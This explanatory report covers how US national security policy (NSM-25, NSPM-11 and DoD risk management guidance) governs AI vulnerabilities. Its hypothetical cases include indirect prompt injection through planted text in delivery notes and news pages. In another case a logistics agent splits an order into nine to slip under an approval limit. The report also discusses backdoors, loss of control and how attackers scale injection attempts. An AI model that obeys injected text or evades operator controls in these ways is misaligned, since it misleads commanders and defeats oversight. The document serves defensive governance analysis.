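# How national security frameworks govern AI vulnerabilities, and how they compare with the frontier-risk debate

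## What an AI vulnerability is, and who governs it

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an artificial intelligence system, or in how people build, supply or use it, that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. Governments handle these weaknesses under two largely separate sets of rules. Civilian laws apply mainly to companies and to products on the open market, while national security and defence agencies have their own rules for the systems that armed forces and intelligence services rely on. Much of the difficulty in applying the agencies' rules to AI comes from their origin in computer security, where "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning.

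### Software flaws and model weaknesses

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an engineer can find in the code. In a typical case, the buffer overflow, a programmer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and forgets to check the name's length. An attacker submits 200 bytes, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory, and with some care the attacker can make the computer run instructions hidden in the surplus. The fault is in a particular line, so the vendor can add a length check and send out a patch that makes machines that install it immune to that attack. Security specialists describe the damage from such flaws as a loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) or availability (access when needed).

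A trained model has no such line. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. Its errors are measured as rates. If a model misreads one report in every thousand and reads 500 a day, the chance of at least one misreading in a week of 3,500 reports is 1 − 0.999^3500, or about 97%. An engineer usually cannot remove the misreading directly, because the same numbers also produce the correct readings. Retraining may lower the rate, but it changes numbers that other behaviour depends on and can introduce new errors.

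Testing can only bound a system's failure rate. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, and a low average rate gives little protection once they find one.

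Diagnosis is also slow. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, Brennen (2026) warned that investigators can need weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. She recommended that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that operators know what to do with it in the meantime. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, found ordinary incident response frameworks inadequate for systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. Operators who cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

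Many AI failures also have no attacker behind them. Brennen cited a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. That figure may understate the share of attacks today, because press reports miss attacks that victims conceal or never notice, and the sample ends before chatbots and AI agents began taking in text from strangers on a large scale. Still, rules aimed only at attackers would have missed nearly all of those incidents.

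### Five kinds of vulnerability

This report sorts AI vulnerabilities into five kinds: attack on the system, failure without an attacker, uninstructed action by an agent, dangerous capability, and dependence on a supplier. No single official framework uses this grouping.

A hypothetical example can illustrate all five. An army brigade uses a logistics agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. The agent reads field reports, compares them with stock records and orders supplies. It runs on a commercial frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time.

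Someone at a subcontractor might attack the system by adding a line to a delivery note that tells the reader to send the next fuel convoy to a different depot. The agent receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it might follow that line. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is a form of adversarial machine learning, a family of attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds and that also includes poisoning the training data. The three classic security properties still describe the damage. Diverted fuel is a loss of integrity, an order history that reveals where units are is a loss of confidentiality, and a flood of junk reports that stalls the agent is a loss of availability.

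The brigade can also run short of fuel without any attacker. When it moves from a temperate exercise area to the Arctic, crews leave engines idling for hours to keep them warm, but the agent still forecasts from older records and orders too little. Engineers call this data drift, which means that the data a model receives in use have come to differ from the data used to build it. Armed forces look for such faults through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system works as specified and suits its use.

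Uninstructed action can occur even when the agent is doing its job well. The agent's task is to keep ammunition above a minimum, and an officer must approve any order above a spending limit. The agent splits one large order into nine small ones, each under the limit. No outsider tricked it and it misread nothing, but it has bypassed a control that its operators set. US agencies call a serious event of this type an "SI control incident". In October 2026 three of them issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which is listed by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The ten practices are voluntary, ExecutiveGov reported, and they address developers who are training and evaluating models, so they do not cover a brigade using a finished one. If the brigade's officers notice the nine orders, they can cancel them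 and tighten the agent's permissions. Loss of control is the more serious situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

A model with a dangerous capability can cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended. The model that orders the brigade's ammunition may also be able to find flaws in other people's software and write the code to exploit them. A clerk with access to it, or a thief with a copy, could use it to attack a port or a power company that has nothing to do with the brigade. "Vulnerability" is an awkward word for this, but the security agencies deal with such capabilities under the same heading as the other problems. These capabilities account for much of what the civilian debate calls frontier risk, which is the risk of very large harm from frontier models, chiefly through weapons of mass destruction,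 cyberattack or loss of control.

The brigade also depends on whoever supplies the model. The supplier may update it overnight, so that last month's tests no longer apply. It may also withdraw the model, or use its terms of use to forbid a task that commanders want done. A supplier in a hostile country might have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on. People disagree about whether a supplier's safety limits are a weakness, since a limit that frustrates a commander may also prevent a disaster.

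Official schemes use fewer categories. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two classes of incident. The first covers attacks on AI, with a working definition based on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The second covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI, with examples ranging from hallucination (confident false output) to help with building a bioweapon. The Arctic fuel shortage, the split orders and the attack on the port would all fall in the second class, although they call for quite different responses. A backdoor from a supplier counts as an attack, but a supplier lawfully withdrawing its model fits neither class well.

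Any scheme that sorts incidents by cause is also hard to apply in practice, because incidents with different causes can look the same. If the brigade's duty officer sees an odd fuel order, a planted instruction, a misreading or a deliberate workaround could have produced it. The officer has to respond before anyone knows the cause, and so before anyone knows which set of guidance applies.

### Why national security systems have separate rules

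A national security system is a US government information system subject to separate security rules. The legal definition, in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), covers systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information. It also covers systems critical to military missions, except those used for routine administrative and business applications, including logistics. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on this definition.

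The rules that apply to the invented agent therefore depend on which reports it reads. If it uses unclassified reports to order rations, it is probably ordinary departmental computing. Once it reads classified reports of where units are, it falls under the rules for national security systems, even if its software hasn't changed.

Secrecy is one reason for the separation. The threats to these systems, and sometimes the systems themselves, are classified, so their defenders cannot work entirely through public standards and public comment. The other reason is political. In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting sensitive but unclassified information on civilian computers. Many in Congress did not want an intelligence agency in that role, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 assigned civilian standards to the body that became NIST. Later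 statutes kept the division. NIST's standards bind civilian agencies but not national security systems, although the people who write the rules for those systems borrow heavily from NIST.

The category of national security systems does not exactly match the military's systems. The fact sheet for Executive Order 14409, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists national security systems, Department of War information systems and civilian federal systems as three separate things to defend. A single military headquarters can run computers of the first two kinds. Presidential memoranda such as NSPM-11 add instructions specific to AI.

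### The bodies

Seven bodies recur in this field, six of them American.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and helps to protect national security systems, and it has a security centre for AI.
- The Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from across the government, sets security policy for those systems.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer sets the military department's rules for networks and cybersecurity.
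- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of data and AI in the department and issues guidance on testing them.
- NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests commercial models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure.
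- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models for serious risks and studies safeguards.

The remits of the two American AI centres overlap only in part. On its page for the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA describes its work as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That phrase could cover almost every failure of the logistics agent, but the next sentence of the definition narrows it to "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". The NSA also presents the work as an extension of secure software development to training data, models and the rest of the development process. On that reading, the Arctic fuel shortage falls outside the centre's remit.

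NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* works mostly on dangerous capabilities and foreign suppliers. Its stated priorities are "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and evaluating adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. Its capability evaluations are unclassified. Its job also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same office measures frontier risk and argues abroad against some of the rules proposed to address that risk.

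### The renamings

Several of these names are new, and documents from 2025 and 2026 use both old and new ones. In September 2025 President Trump authorised the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, because only Congress can change its statutory name.

On 29 September 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, advised companies that very little changes for now. The new term currently has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, the order places no duties on private parties, and agencies need not alter earlier documents. The order also requires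 the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could enact one.

The choice of word invites misreading because it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a bill before Congress similarly defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. In an agency document, however, "SI" covers both a modest stock-forecasting program and a frontier model.

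The two AI centres changed their names to match. NIST's began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform it (NIST, 2025). It became "CAISSI" with the order on super intelligence. The NSA's centre opened as the AI Security Center. In the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, described it as a way to bring together the NSA's scattered AI security work. It is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

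## US presidential rules from 2024 to 2026

A US president can direct federal agencies by memorandum without a vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw the memorandum just as easily. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security, on 24 October 2024. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Both memoranda are addressed to agencies rather than companies, and neither creates rights that an outsider could enforce in court.

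### NSM-25 and its companion framework

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to adopt AI quickly and to limit how they used it. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed limits. It applied wherever AI was part of a national security system, except in autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already covered. Civilian rules applied to agencies' other uses of AI.

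The framework prohibited nine uses. Some, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, were already illegal. Agencies also could not use AI to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. Before a strike, they could use AI to estimate civilian casualties only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

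Below the prohibitions, the framework had a tier of "high-impact" uses, in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. It presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist and handling chemical or biological materials that someone could turn into weapons. The list was open-ended, and agencies had to check every existing or planned use against the general definition. Ordering supplies was not listed, but a reviewer could reasonably have called the brigade's logistics agent high-impact if it worked from classified reports and a bad fuel order could strand a unit.

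An agency that wanted to use high-impact AI first had to write a risk assessment. The assessment had to state the system's purpose, its expected benefits and the ways it might fail, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency also had to ask whether the system's data covered the range of inputs it would encounter, a check that would have exposed the agent's lack of Arctic records. It then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Once the system was running, the agency had to train the operators, monitor performance and make particular people accountable for decisions.

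An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to conclude in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had three days to report it to the department head and the president's national security adviser. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year, but not what they were for.

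Agencies had until late April 2025, 180 days, to begin following these practices. Biden had left office three months before that deadline, and Trump had since ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an Arms Control Association article (Klare, 2026). NSM-25 remained in place until June 2026, but an administration that disliked it was responsible for carrying out most of it. Comparing NSM-25 with NSPM-11 therefore mainly means comparing their texts, and the text of the framework may overstate how much protection it gave in practice.

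### Testing frontier models under NSM-25

Biden also told several agencies to find out how frontier models could be misused. NIST's AI centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, was to lead unclassified tests. Within 180 days it was to seek developers' voluntary cooperation and test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.

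The rules assigned classified tests to agencies with the relevant classified knowledge. The NSA's AI centre was to test for offensive cyber capability, and the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological knowledge. The department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was to test the model both largely as supplied and after fine-tuning (further training on selected material), because fine-tuning may reveal abilities that the original does not show. Agencies had to send safety test results to the institute within 30 days, and the institute was to pass any serious finding to the developer. None of these provisions gave an agency power to block a model's release.

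Under the framework, the agency, rather than the institute, decided whether a model was fit for the agency's own national security work. So the institute would have tested whether the brigade's model could help someone attack a port, and the agency would have tested whether it could be trusted with fuel orders. NSPM-11 has no equivalent set of tests for dangerous capabilities, although Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, created a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release.

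### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) organises the new policy around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fitting it to the task. Agencies may customise a system or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

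The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test its security and function. They must also prevent suppliers from disabling or altering a system without government approval. Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

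The new assurance duty covers every AI technology that the agencies adopt, whereas the old framework's minimum practices were mandatory only for high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel. But NSPM-11 leaves it to later documents to list risky uses, set the sequence of checks before deployment and define when an agency should decide against using a system. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that it expects the pillars to become contract requirements. If so, much will depend on how agencies interpret the memorandum's definitions.

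### What the definitions cover

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11, in brief |
|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment |
| AI incident response | Preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or data spillage, whether or not anyone intended it |
| Reliability | Performing as required and without failure under given conditions |
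| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions |
| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary |

An attacker's instruction hidden in a delivery note is clearly a matter of AI security. The Arctic fuel shortage fits AI incident response, because the definition includes unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions. The agent was reliable in the temperate conditions it was built for, but it was not robust enough to forecast well in the cold. The shortage is probably not a matter of AI security, though. The assurance pillar lists integrity and reliability as separate properties, which suggests that integrity is supposed to mean more than getting the right answer.

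The definition of reliability is hard to apply literally, because no amount of testing can show that a model works "without failure". Somebody has to set an acceptable failure rate for each use, such as ordering fuel or identifying a target. NSPM-11 gives no figures, so these rates will have to be set as part of the testing methods it commissions.

The difficult case is the ammunition order that the agent split into nine to avoid an officer's approval. Nothing leaked and the system stayed available. The definition protects the integrity of AI systems, but nobody had tampered with the agent, its data or its instructions, and the failure was in the army's purchasing procedure. A security specialist might still call the evasion a loss of integrity, since the approval rule no longer worked.

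AI incident response is not an easy fit either, because only a generous reading of its definition covers an agent that does its job well while doing something nobody asked for. If performance means keeping ammunition in stock, the agent in this case performed well. An agency could count compliance with the spending limit as part of performance, but "degradation" implies a decline, and an agent that had always split its orders would not have declined. The reference to technical malfunctions fits better, but the definition gives malfunctions as examples of degraded performance or lost data, and an engineer might find every component working as designed.

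The gap is narrower than this example may suggest. If the agent had posted unit locations on an outside website to get a better forecast, that would be a loss of confidentiality, and deleting its records to hide the orders would be data loss. The definitions do not clearly cover uninstructed actions that cause none of the listed kinds of damage, and these can be useful early warnings. An agent that evades a spending limit today may evade a more important limit after its operators give it wider permissions.

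Biden's NSM-25 defined "AI safety" to include harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models" as well as from accidents and misuse. NSPM-11 doesn't define AI safety. The older memorandum, however, limited AI security to protection from attacks, thefts and damage, which is close to the wording the NSA's centre still uses. NSM-25's companion framework also required oversight officials to document "AI incidents" but didn't define them.

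A good reply to this criticism is that "steerable" and "controllable" already cover the split orders. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes roughly this view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He reads the standard as requiring AI that operators can control when it drifts and cut off when it goes wrong. On this reading, an agent that works around its limits is poorly steered, and one whose workarounds nobody can see or stop is not controllable. An agency that adopted either would breach the assurance pillar.

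The reply works for the design and purchase of a system, but less well for what happens after an incident, because a system can be controllable without anyone being required to control it. If the duty officer notices the nine orders and cancels them, the agent has proved controllable. But NSPM-11 does not then require the officer to record what happened or warn other units that use the same model. The steerability argument also has a weakness, since it depends on treating the spending limit as one of the agent's objectives rather than as a separate rule.

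Six technology companies agreed in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to controls that would keep their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the accord is a promise by suppliers, and it gives military units no procedure to follow.

### What fell due in September and October 2026

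Trump gave agencies until 3 September 2026 (90 days) for some tasks and until 3 October (120 days) for others. Four of the resulting documents would show how the government now handles weaknesses in its own AI.

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget | 3 September | None known |
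| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | None known |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA Director | 3 October | None known |
| Standard TEVV methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA Director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Unclear |

The agencies may have met their deadlines despite the lack of public documents. An annex that is classified by design would not normally be published. White House officials had to review the joint strategy before publication, so it may have been finished on time and still be unpublished. The testing methods go through a similar review, and agencies have to publish them only "where appropriate". The White House required the two bodies to issue the governance policy but did not require them to make it public, whereas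 Biden had ordered that the 2024 framework be public as far as was feasible and lawful.

The governance policy is the closest thing to a replacement for that framework. NSPM-11 requires it to include implementation and reporting rules, and to match the civilian rules in memorandum M-25-21 where appropriate. The Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies writing the policy, was being reorganised at the same time. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which sets out the committee's structure and the NSA Director's role in protecting national security systems. ExecutiveGov reported that it also rescinded two earlier directives.

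The joint strategy could close the gap over uninstructed behaviour, since its title, "risk management and assurance", is broad. But the White House requested it for a narrower stated purpose, to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, so it could reasonably leave out an agent that harms none of the three.

The same two deadlines applied to other tasks, including a plan for more computing power, faster procurement and staff training. Small Wars Journal (2026) also listed terminating contracts with uncooperative suppliers as a 90-day task, but the memorandum sets no deadline for that.

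Changes in adoption have been easier to see. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes NSA and CIA reorganisations as responses to the memorandum. The NSA planned a new AI mission centre within a structure due to begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. The CIA opened a single office to deal with corporate partners, and its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. These announcements don't prove that agencies have neglected assurance, because a new office is easier to publicise than a classified test method.

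### Speed and safeguards

The White House argues that NSM-25 needed replacing because its rules slowed agencies down while rivals pressed ahead. Its *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 calls the earlier memorandum outdated and says it imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The complaint about speed has some merit. The framework required a long series of checks for each high-impact use, and only one official in an agency could waive them, so the process might have been too slow for a unit that needed a new tool during a crisis.

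The text of NSM-25 gives less support to the other charge. Biden asked for changes to procurement rules to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems in a competitive market. He also warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if agencies did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". The White House itself points to agreements in May 2026 that put the products of eight AI companies on classified military networks. NSM-25 was still formally in effect then, so it evidently did not prevent those agreements. It may have delayed others, and it is hard to know how strictly agencies were applying it.

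The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, removed protections without replacing them. EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so. The texts support EPIC's argument, since NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the earlier prohibitions on inferring religion from biometrics and on unlabelled AI intelligence reports, or to the earlier requirement for human involvement in nuclear decisions. Other laws and policies may impose some of the same limits.

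EPIC published its criticism four days after the memorandum, when the governance policy was not due for another three months. That policy may restore some of the old checks. If it exists but stays secret, it may bind agency staff, but no one outside government, including EPIC, can compare it with the earlier rules.

EPIC also objected to the memorandum's phrase about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, and it requires agencies to follow applicable law. But officials who base their checks on its wording may overlook harm to residents who are not citizens.

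Klare, by contrast, sees the June 2026 directives as a turn towards caution, citing the review of frontier models before release and the requirement for rigorous testing in NSPM-11. He attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented limits set by their programmers, and partly to the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. Klare compares the directives with Trump's own 2025 policy, which treated AI as a race and regulation mostly as an obstacle, whereas EPIC compares them with the Biden framework. Both can be right, because NSPM-11 requires more care than Trump's earlier directives did but fewer specific safeguards than NSM-25.

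Some of Klare's evidence is weaker than the rest. The ban on surveillance covers only what is unauthorised or unlawful, and the power to end contracts mainly restrains suppliers that try to limit the government. The testing requirement is the strongest sign of caution, but its force depends on methods whose publication remains uncertain. Crowell & Moring also described the White House accord, signed after Klare's article appeared, as a move in the opposite direction from the trend he describes, towards letting companies police themselves.

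In the Council on Foreign Relations piece, Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including its assurance mechanisms and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. NSM-25 lasted a little over 19 months, and without a statute the next president could rescind its successor just as quickly.

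## How defence cybersecurity rules handle attacks on AI systems

NSPM-11 defines AI security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Pentagon already had a procedure, the Risk Management Framework, for protecting these three properties in any computer system. NIST wrote the framework's general form, and Pentagon Instruction 8510.01 makes the framework compulsory for military systems. A military system may not operate until its authorising official, who accepts the remaining security risk, approves it.

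The Department of Defense adapted the procedure to AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025). The first version came out in July 2024. The second, dated 14 July 2025, mainly added a list of security controls for AI models, as distinct from the computers that run them. It appears to be the current version, because the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, still cites the July 2025 version.

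### The main classes of attack

NIST published an edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. A hypothetical example can illustrate the taxonomy's main classes. A military headquarters uses a large language model to read several hundred documents a day, including foreign news pages and Secret reports from its own units, and to write a morning summary for the commander's staff.

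| Attack | Definition | Example against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | An enemy rewords a shipping notice so that the model filtering incoming documents discards it as irrelevant |
| Poisoning | Corrupting the training data or the model itself | Someone plants articles in the training data so that the model plays down one country's exercises |
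| Privacy attack | Extracting information about the training data or the model | A user questions the model until it reproduces a Secret report from its training data |
| Misuse | Getting round restrictions on what a generative model may produce | A staff member talks the model into helping to write malicious software |
| Prompt injection | Slipping an attacker's instructions into a model's input | A news page carries a hidden line telling the model to leave a certain port out of its summary |

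The classes overlap because attackers can use prompt injection as a method for misuse. NIST separates direct attacks, in which the attacker types into the system, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the system reads. Indirect injection is the greater concern for the headquarters because the attacker doesn't need an account on the military network.

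Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. An attacker could type a database command into the name field of a web form, and a badly written program would run it. A program can prevent this by sending its own command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model receives instructions and documents together, with no equivalent separation. Developers train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, which makes injections succeed less often but does not stop them all.

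DoD relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, to plan against attackers. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue, drawing on real attacks and demonstrations by security teams. Teams can use NIST's taxonomy to name an attack and ATLAS to think through the attacker's sequence of moves. For example, someone targeting the assistant might find out which news sites the headquarters reads, try out wordings on a similar commercial model, and then get the best one onto a page the assistant will read.

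### From categorisation to reauthorisation

Staff at the headquarters first identify the kinds of information the assistant will hold. They then categorise the system by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as low, moderate or high. Civilian agencies apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system, but CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, keeps them separate. The assistant might rate high for confidentiality, because it holds Secret reports, and high for integrity, because commanders may act on its summaries. Its availability rating might be moderate, since staff could read the reports themselves if it were down for a day.

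DoD recommends that teams re-examine a system's outputs at least each time it comes up for reauthorisation. A summary of ten reports may reveal more than any one of them, so an assistant that writes such summaries could need a higher rating than its sources.

The ratings determine a baseline set of controls, which are safeguards such as limits on who can log in. Since October 2023 the Pentagon has required its organisations to choose controls from CNSSI 1253 even for systems that are not national security systems. The legal distinction between the two kinds of system therefore matters less for choosing controls in the military than elsewhere in government.

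DoD suggests about 120 controls and refinements of controls for AI systems in use, and marks whether each applies to the model, the computers around it or both. Several bear on the assistant:

- Input validation checks material before the system processes it.
- Output filtering checks what the system produces.
- Least privilege gives the system only the access it needs.
- Information flow enforcement restricts where data can go.

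Teams may drop or adapt controls (called tailoring) if they document the changes in the system's security plan. They may not skip steps of the framework or accept risks they cannot manage.

The team then has to match its controls to the likely threats. DoD lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including model theft, floods of junk data and "injection attacks". It does not mention prompt injection by name, but it refers teams to ATLAS, which does. A larger problem is that DoD gives only one general instruction for all 23 threats, to secure the operating environment with measures such as encryption, scanning and monitoring. The team has to work out which of the 120 controls would stop which attack. Input validation, for example, works well on a field that should contain a date, but less well on a news article, which can contain almost any sentence.

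DoD divides the assistant in two for the assessment. The infrastructure layer (servers, storage and networks) goes through the full framework and needs an authorisation to operate. The model doesn't need its own authorisation and goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, in which staff examine its origin, training background and test results, and add this evidence to the infrastructure's file. Adding a new model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, unless the authorising official decides that the risk has changed. This is sensible for a routine component, but a new version of a language model may respond quite differently to the same injected text, so an official would have good reason to ask for new attack tests before the headquarters switched models.

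Administrators fix any high- or critical-severity flaws that scanning finds in the infrastructure, and data scientists then retest the model to check whether the fixes have disrupted it. If a security team also gave the assistant 2,000 documents containing hidden instructions and it followed the instructions in 20 of them, the attack success rate would be 1%.

DoD requires teams to track unmitigated risks in a Plan of Action and Milestones, which lists a remedy and a target date for each known weakness, and to close them. A finding that a system is vulnerable to prompt injection belongs in this plan. An entry for a missing patch closes when an administrator installs the patch, but nobody can give a date by which prompt injection will stop working. The team could instead set a target it can meet, such as attacks succeeding less than 0.1% of the time on an agreed test.

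The authorising official then reviews the whole file. If a serious finding remains, the official can either refuse to authorise the assistant or justify its use in the plan and note the remaining risks.

Once the assistant is running, the cybersecurity team must review its controls at least once a year and should apply the patches that US Cyber Command calls for. The team also watches for odd behaviour, floods of junk data and queries meant to make monitoring too expensive. An authorising official may sometimes accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all, with a written justification and a formal exception to policy. Such an exception would be hard to defend for an assistant with a known injection problem.

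### Why a low failure rate is not a patch

Even a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can plant instructions on many pages or wait while the assistant reads new ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) by the 100th.

If the developer retrains the model and cuts the rate to 0.1%, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. The attacker can offset a tenfold improvement in resistance by planting ten times as many documents, which are easy to produce. By contrast, a correct patch for an ordinary software flaw stops every attempt to exploit it, no matter how many the attacker makes.

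The assumption of independence matters. Suppose the 1% average comes from one wording in a hundred that always works, while the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, but one who tries all 100 wordings is certain to succeed. The attacker may then be able to use the successful wording on every other system that uses the same model. An attacker who can't see the summaries would find it harder to learn which wordings work, which is one advantage of a classified network.

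An authorising official can't stop every injection from succeeding, but can limit the harm from those that do. The most dependable measures work even when the model obeys the injected instruction. For example, a hidden instruction to send out Secret reports will fail if the assistant has no outbound connection. The official could also require the headquarters to summarise foreign web pages in a separate session with no access to those reports. If staff configure them correctly, both measures protect confidentiality about as firmly as a patch would.

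Integrity is harder to protect because an assistant that can write summaries can also write misleading ones. The official could require analysts to check the summaries against the original documents. If they caught 90% of the manipulated ones, the chance that an attempt would succeed and escape notice would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Analysts may catch fewer than that, because a line that makes the assistant leave out a port produces a summary in which nothing looks wrong. They would need to look for what is missing, perhaps by comparing the summary with a list of places they expect to see.

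The official can also attach conditions to the approval. DoD prescribes an "Authorization to Operate with Conditions" for systems that have skipped steps or lack enough evidence. For the assistant, an official might approve six months of use, require a new attack test each month and order a shutdown if more than 2% of attacks succeed. If commanders would act on the summary without checking it further, it may be better to refuse authorisation.

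### What the guide leaves to others

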